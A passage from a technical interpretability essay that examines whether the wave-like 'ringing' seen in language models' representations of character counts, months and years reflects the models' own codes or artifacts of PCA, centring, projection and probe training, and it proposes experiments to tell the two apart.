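| 75 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.016 | below 0.0001 |

At moderate sharpness, the softmax suppresses the sidelobe well but barely separates values five steps apart. The width of the main lobe therefore limits precision more than the ringing does.

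The protection fails if the sharpness is low. At a sharpness of 1, the sidelobe gets 44 per cent of the peak's weight. The protection also weakens as tokens accumulate at the sidelobe. Even at a sharpness of 5, 63 tokens there together get as much weight as one at the peak.

It is harder when no token matches well, because the softmax weights still add up to 1 and the head attends to whatever scores highest. Having no good match is normal early in a line of fixed-width text, since all the earlier newlines carry the same width and are equally far from the count. The head then needs another token to attend to, with a score between the sidelobe and the peak.

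If that token's score corresponds to a cosine of 0.6 and the sharpness is again 5, a single newline gets 88 per cent of the attention at the peak and 10 per cent at the sidelobe. Twenty earlier newlines, all at the sidelobe, would together get 70 per cent, and the head would signal the end of the line much too early. Raising the sharpness to 10 lowers their combined share to 21 per cent.

Gurnee and colleagues do not report a test of this protection. Their probes for the characters remaining stop below 40, while the equal-weight estimate for six components puts the first positive sidelobe about 57 counts away. Measuring attention to the newlines at that distance as the number of earlier lines grows would be a useful check. Components that read the count linearly, without a softmax, would need another way to handle the sidelobes.

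### Removing and replacing the count

Gurnee and colleagues removed the count subspace to test whether the model uses it. At one early layer, they set the activations to zero along the leading principal components of the count's mean vectors. The model's predictions became much worse when the next token was a newline and changed little otherwise. As a control, they removed the same number of random dimensions.

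They then changed the count in the "aluminum" example. At three neighbouring early layers, they subtracted the mean vector for the actual count, 42, and added the one for a different count. They changed the counts on the last two tokens together, keeping them six characters apart so they stayed consistent. Substituting only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change the line-break decision. The same two experiments also worked on the two-dimensional code for the characters remaining.

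Another test changed the text instead of the activations. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", a marker in listings of code changes. Inserting it into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line length drew their attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction. Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 two-character strings, and most left the newline as the top prediction. The few that disrupted it were mostly code symbols or delimiters, and the drop in the newline's probability correlated with how much each string diverted the heads' attention. This supports the researchers' account of where the count comes from, but it does not test the shape of the code.

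The removal and substitution experiments show that the model uses the subspace, but they do not show that ringing helps. Removing the subspace deletes the count along with the ringing. In the substitution experiment, every replacement vector lies on the same curve, so the count changes but the curve's shape does not.

The evidence from open models has similar limits. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the ends of two strings of 30 to 50 characters with activations from strings of 10 to 24. Llama then ended a third string near the shorter length. Because they replaced everything at those tokens, the result shows where the model stores the length but doesn't isolate the curve's effect. Bassi and Tomar replaced only three directions, but they measured the effect on probes instead of on the model's output. They also warn that replacing part of an activation can trigger parallel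 pathways.

### Whether the shape itself helps

Todd and colleagues came closer to testing the shape. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the three leading count directions raised the average line-breaking error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions had little or no effect. They then trained small additions to the model's weights towards different targets for the count, without using the model's predictions. They trained on widths up to 150 and tested up to 300.

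| Training target | Average error in characters |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.5 |
| Ideal helix | 7.3 |
| Count read by one linear probe | 7.9 |
| Evenly spaced line | 8.4 |
| Ideal helix in three random dimensions | 10.6 |
| Correct next tokens (ordinary training) | 4.6 |

The helix was the best training target for the count, but it beat a plain linear readout by only 0.6 characters. Most of the improvement therefore came from representing the count more accurately, and the helical shape added a little. Copying the improved helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error only from 13.5 to 12.9. Copying 1,024 of the 4,096 dimensions reduced it to 9.3, so most of the benefit lay outside the three dimensions that the training targeted.

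Even the 0.6 characters are not evidence for ringing, because this helix makes one slow turn and lacks the faster waves behind Haiku's stripes. A direct test would taper the waves to reduce the sidelobes while keeping the count equally accurate. It would also have to retrain the later layers, since heads adapted to the original code could fail from the change in scale alone.

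## Where the neighbour-only similarity comes from

The argument for ringing starts from a target in which each value resembles only its neighbours, but nobody has derived that target from a language model's training objective. It could come from the task, because a model that counts characters has to distinguish nearby counts despite noise. It could also come from the training text, in which the names of nearby months or years tend to appear together.

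### A target set by the task

Gurnee and colleagues note in a footnote that giving every count its own orthogonal direction would not be robust to errors in the estimated count.

That remark is enough to construct a target. Suppose each count has its own direction, and the model stores a mixture of these directions because its estimate is uncertain. Let *q*(*e*) be the weight on the count that is wrong by *e*. The inner product of the vectors for two counts *d* apart is then

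Σ *q*(*e*) *q*(*e* − *d*)

The similarity between two counts *d* apart is the overlap between two copies of the error distribution, one shifted by *d*. A flat distribution gives the triangular band from earlier sections. A bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 5 characters, which is about the error of the probes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives cosines of 0.78 between counts 5 apart, 0.37 at 10 and 0.02 at 20. With 150 values on a circle, reducing this band to rank 5 gives a lowest cosine of −0.21. If the error grows with the count, the band also widens, as it does in Haiku.

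The construction shows that noise could produce a suitable band, but it does not show that training rewards one. In Llama-3.1-8B, Todd and colleagues found that ordinary training on line-breaking reduced the error more than training towards an ideal helix did, yet hardly changed the shape of the curve. The share of variance that the helix explains rose only from 69 to 73 per cent, compared with 93 per cent after the helix training. The model therefore became much better at line-breaking with little change to this shape. But it already had the curve before this extra training, so the experiment does not explain why the curve formed.

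### A target set by the text

Karkada and colleagues derive the target from how often words appear near each other. Let *P*ᵢⱼ be the probability that words *i* and *j* occur together within a short window of text, and let *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ be their separate frequencies. The normalised co-occurrence matrix has the entries

*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

An entry is zero if the two words occur together as often as chance would predict, ⅔ if they do so twice as often, and −⅔ if half as often. All entries lie between −2 and 2.

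Word2vec, a widely used algorithm for learning word embeddings, approximately minimises the squared error between the inner products of its vectors and *M*. Rank-*k* truncation solves the same least-squares problem, but here the target comes from the text.

The main assumption is that, within a family such as the months, *M*ᵢⱼ depends only on the time between *i* and *j*. For the months, this makes the table circulant, so its eigenvectors are waves. A month at angle φ in the year has the coordinates

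√(2/12) (√λ₁ cos φ, √λ₁ sin φ, √λ₂ cos 2φ, √λ₂ sin 2φ, …)

Years do not wrap round, so their ends matter. Karkada and colleagues solve this case for an exponential profile, e^(−*d*/σ), where *d* is the distance between two years and σ sets how quickly similarity falls. They place the years on an interval from −1 to 1 and let the number of years grow, which turns the eigenvector into a function *v*(*x*) and the matrix multiplication into an integral:

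λ*v*(*x*) = ∫ e^(−|*x* − *y*|/σ) *v*(*y*) d*y*

Differentiating the exponential twice gives the same function divided by σ², except at the kink in the middle. Subtracting σ² times the second derivative from each side therefore removes the integral and leaves

λ(*v* − σ²*v*″) = 2σ*v*

The solutions are waves. For a wave with *v*″ = −*k*²*v*, the eigenvalue is λ = 2σ/(1 + σ²*k*²), so its amplitude along the corresponding principal component is

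√(2σ/(1 + σ²*k*²))

The ends determine which values of *k* are possible. At *x* = 1, all the other years lie to the left, so the integral is falling at the rate 1/σ and *v*′(1) = −*v*(1)/σ. For *v* = sin *kx*, this gives

tan *k* = −σ*k*

Subtracting the average leaves these sines unchanged but shifts the cosines, whose condition becomes

tan *k* = *k*/(1 + σ(1 + σ)*k*²)

The principal components alternate between sines and shifted cosines. The *n*-th one completes between *n*/2 and (*n* + 1)/2 cycles across the range, depending on σ. The table compares a wide profile, which shrinks by a factor of e over half the range, with a narrow one, which does so over 10 of the 150 values.

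| Principal component | Cycles, σ = 1 | Share of variance | Cycles, σ = 0.13 | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 45% | 0.89 | 13% |
| 2 | 1.05 | 20% | 1.27 | 12% |
| 3 | 1.56 | 9% | 1.79 | 10% |
| 4 | 2.02 | 6% | 2.22 | 8% |

When the profile is very wide, the first component approaches half a wave, as in the cosine family for values on a line. When the profile is very narrow, the component approaches a full wave, as in the sine family.

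### Months and years

Karkada and colleagues tested the assumption on English Wikipedia, using the 25,000 most frequent words and windows of up to 16 words on either side. The table for the months is close to circulant, and an exponential fits its profile well except on the diagonal. Adding the same amount to every diagonal entry raises all the eigenvalues equally, so this misfit does not affect the waves or their order. The profile for calendar years falls below zero and levels off, so they fitted it with an exponential plus a constant.

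The word vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 follow the predicted curves, with kinks at the two world wars because the many Wikipedia articles about the war years disturb the symmetry. The vectors for the 365 calendar dates also follow the predicted curves when the analysis treats each date as one word. Karkada and colleagues computed these vectors directly from the eigenvectors of *M*, so the agreement supports the assumed symmetry and profile but does not test whether word2vec would learn the same vectors.

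They also examined Google's open language model Gemma 2 2B, using prompts such as "The month of the year is January". Its activations form a similar loop for the months and rippled curve for the years. "May" is out of place when the prompt is only the month's name, because the word is also a verb. The full sentence largely corrects this.

The bright stripes away from the diagonal in Gemma's similarity matrix for years come from tokenization, not ringing. Gemma reads each digit as a separate token, so years with the same last digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, have similar vectors.

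### Ripples without ringing

The main theorems assume enough dimensions to reproduce *M* exactly, so the curve can ripple without its similarities ringing. They also assume that *M* has no negative eigenvalues.

Subtracting the average vector introduces ringing into the similarities. With σ = 1, the cosine between the first value and the others falls steadily to 0.14 before the subtraction. Afterwards, it falls to −0.44 about 70 per cent of the way along the range, then rises to −0.23 at the far end. Karkada and colleagues show the similarities for years without this subtraction, so the underlying profile remains visible.

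Real text violates the condition on the eigenvalues, because the Wikipedia matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Word2vec can still fit the negative ones because it learns two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context. With enough dimensions, the inner products among the word vectors reproduce a version of *M* in which the negative eigenvalues have become positive. This is why the theory usually gets the overall size of the waves wrong, although it predicts their frequencies and relative sizes well.

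When there are too few dimensions for every pattern in the language, truncation applies to the matrix for the whole vocabulary, so the waves for the months must share the available dimensions with all the other patterns. If truncation removes seasonal waves whose eigenvalues are still large, the similarities between months will ring, as those of the exponential profile did at rank 5.

Prieto and colleagues also start from the statistics of text, but they train their networks for a different target, recovering words. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the vectors for the months formed a circle that matched how often the months occurred together. With more dimensions, the vectors became closer to perpendicular and the circle disappeared. Roman numerals kept their order at numbers of dimensions where the months had lost theirs.

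The two models would differ if they had unlimited dimensions. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, January and February would still be similar, because their co-occurrence is the target. In the network that recovers words, each word would resemble only itself. Neighbouring months become similar in that network because it has too few dimensions to keep them apart, although the text still determines which months end up close together. The network's behaviour is closer to Gurnee and colleagues' description of ringing as interference.

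### Removing the co-occurrences between months

Karkada and colleagues then removed the direct evidence that months are related by replacing the co-occurrence probability of every pair of months with the value expected by chance. This sets all 144 month-to-month entries of *M* to zero. The months' 1,000-dimensional word vectors still lay round a circle in the correct order, and their inner products closely matched the deleted entries.

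A model that reproduced every entry exactly would also have reproduced the zeros. Limiting the dimensions therefore restored the smooth profile in this experiment.

The information about the order of the months came from how often other words occur near each month's name. "Ski", for instance, occurs more often near "December" than near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. With words drawn from the 100 most seasonal, the error fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of words used.

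To explain this, Karkada and colleagues model the time of year as a hidden variable. Each word *i* has a preferred date *t*ᵢ, and its frequency at date *t* is its average frequency multiplied by 1 + *g*(*t* − *t*ᵢ), where *g* has a peak at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words occur independently once the date is fixed, two words with preferred dates Δ apart occur together more often than chance by the fraction

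average over *u* of *g*(*u*) *g*(*u* + Δ)

The eigenvalues of the slow seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. The deleted block is 12 by 12, with entries between −2 and 2, so removing it shifts each eigenvalue by at most 24. With enough seasonal words, that shift is small compared with the gaps between the leading eigenvalues, and their eigenvectors barely change.

Like the formula for noisy counts, this one gives the overlap between two shifted copies of the same function. For counts, the function describes the error in the model's estimate, and for months it describes how a word's use varies over the year. Either the task or the text can therefore produce similar bands, and the shape of a band alone does not identify its origin. The seasonal overlap averages to zero over the year, so it must be negative for some pairs of dates. But if *g* falls steadily on both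 sides of its peak, the overlap also falls steadily as the dates get further apart, without a rebound.

### Other symmetries

The months' co-occurrences stay about the same if we shift every month forward by one. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory to other symmetries. A group here is a set of transformations that includes the reverse of each one and the result of doing any two in a row. They prove that if the transformations in a group leave the co-occurrences unchanged, the word vectors are built from a fixed set of patterns for that group. On a circle, these patterns are the Fourier waves.

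The test on months used a Wikipedia extract of 17 million words. The first four principal components matched the prediction with an average cosine of 0.96 per month, compared with 0.35 when the months' names were shuffled. Separating the month "May" from the verb had raised the match from 0.90 to 0.96. The prediction takes its profile from the same text and allows a separate rotation or reflection of each plane. It therefore tests how symmetric the statistics are and does not explain why they have that profile.

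Storan and colleagues also analysed the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach, where the prediction for the two leading dimensions had an average cosine of 0.98. Those dimensions arrange the chords by fifths rather than by pitch. Moving a major chord up a semitone turns it by 150°, while moving it up a fifth, which is seven semitones, turns it by only 30°. Symmetry thus produces waves, but they vary slowly from one pitch to the next only if chords on neighbouring pitches tend to occur together, which is a separate property of the data.

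Stars and constellations lie on a sphere, so the corresponding patterns are waves on that sphere. In activations from Mistral Large 2, an open language model, the slowest waves matched the objects' true positions in the sky with an average cosine of 0.92. Vectors computed from four stargazing guides reached 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions. The theorems cover word embeddings, so Storan and colleagues describe applying them to a language model's activations as an empirical premise.

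### Character counts

Neither explanation fully covers character counts. The co-occurrence theory relies on how often words appear together, and no word in ordinary text indicates that the line has reached 42 characters. Token length fits the theory better because it is a property of the tokens themselves, but nobody has tested whether the co-occurrence of two tokens depends on the difference in their lengths.

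Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku's attention heads compute the count from the tokens since the last newline. Each of the main counting heads in the first layer attends only to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The switch point differs between heads. The output is roughly the number of tokens multiplied by an average length of four characters, with a correction for longer or shorter tokens.

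Attention moves gradually away from the newline, so nearby counts tend to produce similar outputs. Some of the similarity between neighbours could therefore be a by-product of how the heads count. This would not explain why distant counts should be unrelated.

One could extend the theory by treating each count as an invisible word. In text, a count of 42 is soon followed by 46 or 50, so nearby counts occur close together. Karkada and colleagues suggest that, similarly, animals learning to predict the next position along a path would develop waves. But a line break puts the last counts of one line next to the first counts of the next. In text with a single line width, the counts should therefore form a loop, like the months.

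Even with this extension, the text alone would not explain why the main lobe in Haiku narrows over the first four layers, since the statistics of the text are the same for every layer. An estimate that becomes more accurate over those layers would explain it. To separate the two origins, one could train two small transformers on the same wrapped text and leave newline predictions out of the training objective for one of them, so that only the other is trained to break lines correctly.

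A task can create an ordered representation without correlations in the text. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the compass direction from one US city to another, using the 1,000 largest cities. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the data contained no correlations between cities. The network still learned their map coordinates, and a linear probe located cities left out of the probe's training with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the directions that encode these coordinates left the network's accuracy at 93 per cent, while removing them reduced it to 22 per cent.

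Conversely, a model may represent a quantity on a curve that matches the text but compute with a different representation. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama represents months on a circle when it reads them. But to answer questions such as "Which month is six months after August?", it adds ordinary numbers, using waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. It uses the same neurons for weekdays and hours, even though those cycles have different lengths.

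## Whether the ripples belong to the model or to the analysis

PCA produces waves from many kinds of ordered data, even when nothing in the data oscillates. A twisting curve in a PCA plot is therefore weak evidence that a model uses waves. This objection applies less to ringing, because similarities can be computed from the full vectors without PCA. But other steps in the analysis, such as subtracting the average or training probes, can also change the similarities.

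### Waves from data that do not oscillate

Such waves have misled researchers in several fields. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* (2020) describes two cases. In a 1994 book, Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues applied PCA to human genetic data and read the periodic patterns they found as traces of ancient migrations. Geneticists showed in 2008 that PCA generally produces such waves from spatial data, with or without a migration. In 2016, a study plotted a neural network's weights during training and found loops that were hard to explain.

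*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) explained the loops by showing that a random walk produces them too. Suppose a point takes steps of length 1 in random directions through a space with far more dimensions than steps. Random directions in such a space are almost perpendicular, so we can treat the steps as exactly perpendicular.

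Let *G* be the centred Gram matrix of the *n* points on the walk, and let *D* be the matrix that turns a list into the differences between neighbouring entries. Then *DGD*ᵀ contains the inner products between the steps, so it is the identity matrix. The product *D*ᵀ*D* is the Laplacian *L* of a path graph, whose eigenvectors are cosines. Multiplying *DGD*ᵀ = *I* by *D*ᵀ on the left and *D* on the right gives

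*LGL* = *L*

Apply both sides to a cosine *c* that completes *k* half-waves, with *Lc* = ℓ*c*, and divide by ℓ. This leaves *L*(*Gc*) = *c*. Since *c* and *Gc* both average to zero, *Gc* = *c*/ℓ. The principal components of the walk are therefore the same cosines, with eigenvalues

1/ℓ = 1/(2 − 2 cos(π*k*/*n*)) ≈ *n*²/(π²*k*²)

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derive these eigenvalues by treating the matrices as approximately circulant. In their simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, plotting one component against another gave smooth looping figures, called Lissajous curves, that closely matched the prediction, even though the walk has no built-in tendency to turn back.

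Data can have perpendicular steps without being random. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, analysed 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives. A three-dimensional map of the members, based on how often they disagreed, showed two horseshoes, one for each party. In their model, members stand along a line from left to right, and each bill divides the line at one point. A step from one member to the next changes only the votes on bills that divide those two. No two steps change the votes on the same bill, so the steps are perpendicular. PCA on such votes must therefore give the same cosines as the random walk.

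Ecologists find horseshoe-shaped curves in their data when species change gradually with altitude or distance from water. The order of the points along the curve is real, but the bend is misleading, and ecologists have methods for removing it. Applying those methods to the code for a character count would also remove the curvature under dispute.

In neuroscience, slight errors in timing can produce waves. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all respond with the same bump *z*(*t*), each with its own strength *a*ᵢ, but recorded with small time shifts τᵢ. The response of neuron *i* is then approximately

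*a*ᵢ*z*(*t*) + *a*ᵢτᵢ*z*′(*t*)

When PCA is applied to slightly shifted copies of a bump, it finds the bump and then its derivative, which has one positive and one negative lobe. Larger shifts add higher derivatives with more lobes. Such shifts are unavoidable when researchers record neurons in separate sessions. In a transformer, researchers record all the coordinates for the same token at once, so if different coordinates peak at different counts, the shifts come from the model.

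In a study of "phantom oscillations", Shinn (2023) showed that smoothness in the data is enough to produce waves in the principal components. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on that study by Dyer and Kording (2023), compares PCA on smooth data to a filter that keeps only low frequencies. Very different signals look alike after such filtering, so their principal components cannot be used to identify what generated them. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives a similar connection between PCA and Fourier analysis for physical systems on grids of any dimension, provided that the same rules apply everywhere on the grid.

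Other methods may recover structure that PCA misses, but they have their own biases. Dyer and Kording point out that jPCA, a method designed to find rotations in neural activity, has found them in data that contain none. Isomap, which measures distances along a curve, can show that the points form a single line, but it discards the bends by straightening the line.

### How much variance a few components should hold

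Because the sum of 1/*k*² over all *k* is π²/6, component *k* of a long random walk holds a share of

6/(π²*k*²)

of the variance. The first component holds 61 per cent, the second 15 and the third 7. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also consider a walk with momentum, in which each step is a fixed multiple of the previous step plus a new random one. With a multiple of 0.9 and 150 steps, their formula concentrates the variance further.

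| Data | First three components | First six components |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 83% | 91% |
| Random walk with momentum | 93% | 98% |
| GPT-2, character count | 79% | 82% |
| Other open models, character count | 94–98% | 97–99% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, character count | | 95% |
| Triangular band on a circle, in 150 dimensions | 31% | 57% |

The figures for open models are from T-Tech, and the figure for Haiku is from Gurnee and colleagues. The last row is for the band from earlier sections that reaches 15 steps, after subtracting the average but before any truncation. A smooth random curve can thus concentrate its variance in a few components as much as the models do, so a high share in those components is weak evidence for a purposeful code of waves. But it is evidence against a model storing the narrow band in full, because that band's variance would be spread over many more components.

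The turning of the curve is also less distinctive than it looks, because an ideal random walk turns in a similar way. Applied to the first two components of a 150-step walk, T-Tech's method gives a period of about 184 characters and an R² of 0.98, with every step turning in the same direction. The result for Llama-3.1-8B clearly differs only in its period, which was 155 characters.

The order of the components differs more. In a random walk, the component that changes steadily from one end to the other comes first, with 61 per cent of the variance, and a constant drift would strengthen it. In Llama-3.1-8B, Todd and colleagues found that two rotating components came first and the steadily increasing component came third. A simple random walk therefore doesn't describe Llama's representation of the count, although another smooth process might.

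### The random walk does not ring

Before subtracting the average, the inner product of points *i* and *j* on the walk, counted from the origin, is the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of *i* and *j*. It is never negative. After subtracting the average, two points at fractions *s* and *t* of the way along, with *s* the smaller, have the inner product

*n*(1/3 − *t* + (*s*² + *t*²)/2)

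As *t* increases towards 1, this can only fall, and by symmetry the same holds for points on the other side. The centred inner products therefore become negative with distance and never rise again, even though the PCA plot has many waves.

The cosines behave slightly differently because the centred vectors vary in length, with squared lengths four times as large at the ends of the walk as in the middle. The cosine with the first point is −0.25 halfway along, falls to −0.61 at about three quarters of the way, and rises to −0.5 at the end. The varying lengths alone can therefore cause a small rebound, but here the cosine stays well below zero.

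The unequal lengths also show that the centred Gram matrix is not Toeplitz. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* attributes the waves to this matrix being nearly Toeplitz, but that explanation is only rough for a random walk. The Laplacian gives the cosines without this assumption.

### Subtracting the average

Subtracting the average vector turns each entry of the Gram matrix into

entry − row average − column average + overall average

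Karkada and colleagues write centring as multiplying the similarity matrix on both sides by the same centring matrix. On a circle, all the row averages are equal, so centring lowers every similarity by the same amount and cannot create a rise.

On a line, values near the ends have fewer close neighbours and so have lower row averages. Subtracting less from their entries can produce a rebound. If the original similarity of two values *d* steps apart is *s*(*d*), the centred similarity between the two ends is

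*s*(*n* − 1) − [*n* *s*(0) + 2*s*(1) + 4*s*(2) + … + 2(*n* − 1)*s*(*n* − 1)]/*n*²

The weights in the second term add up to 1, so it is an average of the profile over all distances. If the profile falls steadily, its average is at least as large as its last value, and the result cannot be positive. Centring can therefore make the ends less negative than the middle but cannot make them positively similar. This proof covers only the two end values and assumes the same profile all along the range.

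Positive stripes beyond the negative ones are therefore better evidence of ringing than negative similarities are. Gurnee and colleagues found such stripes in all three sets of vectors from Haiku. But if they did not centre the mean vectors, a vector common to all of them could have raised a weak rebound above zero.

Centring can also change the waves themselves. Diaconis and colleagues show that centring leaves an eigenvector nearly unchanged if its entries average to about zero or if the rows of the matrix have nearly equal sums. Their voting data satisfy both conditions.

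### Projecting before computing cosines

In Gurnee and colleagues' toy model, the stripes appear only after projection onto five dimensions. If Haiku stored the band in 150 dimensions, projecting its vectors onto six components would produce stripes that the model did not have.

The share of variance limits this effect. Split each centred mean vector into its part within the first six components and a remainder perpendicular to them. Suppose the six components hold 95 per cent of every vector's squared length. For unit vectors, the full cosine is then

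0.95 × (cosine after projection) + (inner product of the remainders)

Each remainder has a squared length of 0.05, so the inner product of any two lies between −0.05 and 0.05. A projected cosine of 0.17 therefore means a full cosine between 0.11 and 0.21, and a projected trough of −0.22 means a full cosine between −0.26 and −0.16. Any sidelobe above about 0.053 in the projection must also be positive in the full space.

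The same formula shows how projection misleads in the triangular example, where five components hold only 47 per cent of the squared length. At 44 steps, the projected cosine of −0.22 contributes −0.10 to the full cosine and the remainders contribute 0.10, so the full cosine is zero. For Haiku's probes, the first six components hold 82 per cent of the variance and the remainders could contribute up to 0.18, so they could not cancel a projected sidelobe larger than about 0.22, but they could cancel a smaller one.

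Gurnee and colleagues do not say whether they projected the vectors before computing their cosines. For the means, projection would make little difference if they were centred and the 5 per cent of variance outside the six components is spread evenly over the counts. But a few counts could account for much more of it than the rest. If a fifth of one vector's squared length lies outside the six components, projection can shift its cosine with a vector that has only 5 per cent outside by 0.10. The largest counts are the most likely exceptions, because their means come only from text with wide lines.

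Projection does not make every smooth curve ring. If we keep only the first six components of the random walk, the inner products with its first point still fall all the way to the end, and so do those with its middle point.

### Averaging and training probes

Averaging many tokens with the same count is more likely to hide ringing than to create it. Suppose the model's internal estimate of the count has a bell-shaped error with standard deviation σ. The mean vector for a count then averages the curve over nearby positions, which multiplies a wave that advances by ω radians per character by

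e^(−ω²σ²/2)

Averaging with σ = 5 characters reduces a wave with one cycle over 150 characters by 2 per cent, one with two cycles by 8 per cent and one with three by 18 per cent. The averaged curve is a tapered version of the original, with weaker sidelobes.

However, the means also reflect anything else that varies with the count, such as the line width or the number of words so far. More data would make such a curve smoother but would not separate these quantities from the count.

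Training a probe can create ringing from mean vectors that have none. Take one least-squares probe per count, trained to output 1 for its own count and 0 for the others. If the noise has the same variance in every direction, a wave with eigenvalue λ in the Gram matrix of the centred means has an eigenvalue proportional to

λ/(λ + ν)²

in the Gram matrix of the probes, where ν is *n* times the noise variance. This is largest when λ equals ν. The probes therefore weaken the strongest, slowest waves and give more weight to those that only just stand out from the noise.

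For 150 values on a circle with a Gaussian profile whose standard deviation is 25 steps, the means do not ring. After centring, the cosines between them fall steadily to −0.68 at the opposite point. When the noise corresponds to a counting error of about 5 steps (ν = 6), the least-squares probes ring clearly, with cosines that fall to −0.57 at 36 steps and then rise to 0.14 at the opposite point.

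Gurnee and colleagues trained their probes with a softmax over all 150 counts. This changes the result because, when the noise is equal in every direction, the best softmax weights are proportional to the centred means, apart from a vector shared by all the probes. The cosines of the probes then match those of the means. Noise that is weaker along the faster waves would still exaggerate the sidelobes.

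The feature decoders avoid several of these problems because the crosscoder learns them in the full space, without averaging by count. Their positive stripes are therefore the best evidence that the ringing is in Haiku's activations, but there are only ten vectors, and the crosscoder's training has its own biases.

### The same analysis on different models

If the same analysis produces waves for one model but not for another, the method alone cannot be responsible. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) applied PCA to the number embeddings of several models. Most showed fairly regular waves, but OLMo 2 32B showed little regularity. T-Tech's results for GPT-2 provide a similar contrast for character counts. These differences show that models vary in how smoothly they arrange the numbers, but they don't establish that any of the models use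 waves.

GPT-2's learned position vectors are the clearest case of ringing that belongs to a model. These vectors are stored weights, so Luo and Love could compare them without averaging over texts, training probes or applying PCA. The oscillation they found is missing from most sizes of OPT.

Karkada and colleagues compare their predictions with whole similarity matrices as well as plots of two or three components, which helps because a whole matrix is harder to match by accident.

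In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether their principal components were phantom oscillations. They trained networks to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The vectors for these numbers formed a helix in the first three components.

They offered two arguments that the components were meaningful. In the first, they set all but the leading components of the activations to zero and ran the rest of the network. A fairly small number of components preserved most of the network's accuracy. This shows that the retained directions contain useful information, but the leading components of a random walk would also preserve most of its information.

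Their other argument is based on the shapes of the components. Phantom oscillations typically have a different frequency in each component, and the slower ones account for more variance. Some of the network's components instead separated even from odd numbers, and one formed a staircase that resembled a prediction of the shell model of the nucleus. Smoothness cannot explain an even-odd split, because neighbouring numbers fall on opposite sides of it. But this argument does not apply to the slow helix, which changes smoothly.

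Kitouni and colleagues obtained better evidence about the helix by fitting one to the vectors and varying its dimensions. Stretching it along its axis shifted the predicted binding energy by a constant amount, and increasing its radius sharpened the arcs in the predictions. The helix also appeared only in networks trained to predict binding energy. The network therefore uses the helix, though these tests concern ripple and do not measure ringing.

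### Tests that would separate the model from the method

The simplest test for character counts is to publish the similarities between the full mean vectors, with and without subtracting the average, along with the vectors' lengths. A stripe that is positive after centring and above the projection bound would be hard to attribute to either centring or projection. Computing each similarity between means from two separate sets of documents would also remove most of the random noise. To control for line width, one set could use narrow lines and the other wide ones, with the comparison limited to counts that occur in both.

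Artificial data should go through the same analysis. Random smooth curves with the same vector lengths, similarity between neighbours and share of variance in six components would be a fairer comparison than shuffled counts, because shuffling destroys smoothness as well as ringing. In so few dimensions, distant points on such curves will often have large positive or negative similarities by chance. These similarities should form irregular patches that differ from curve to curve, whereas ringing should produce stripes that follow the diagonal. If the code dilates, the stripes should spread apart in step with the main lobe.

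The most informative experiment would change one wave at a time. Gurnee and colleagues substituted the count within all six dimensions at once, so their experiment does not show what each wave contributes. A researcher could instead write the mean vectors as a sum of waves and, for each token, subtract the part that one wave contributes at that token's count. Subtracting a random vector of the same length would be a control.

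Removing any useful direction should increase the errors, so the test depends on which errors increase. In the equal-weight code with five dimensions, removing the two-cycle wave leaves the cosines (1 + 2 cos φ)/3. These fall to half their peak at a distance of 31 counts out of 150, up from 18, so the model should confuse counts that are moderately close. Removing the one-cycle wave leaves (1 + 2 cos 2φ)/3, which makes counts 75 apart identical. The model should then confuse distant counts and might break a line 75 characters short of the margin.
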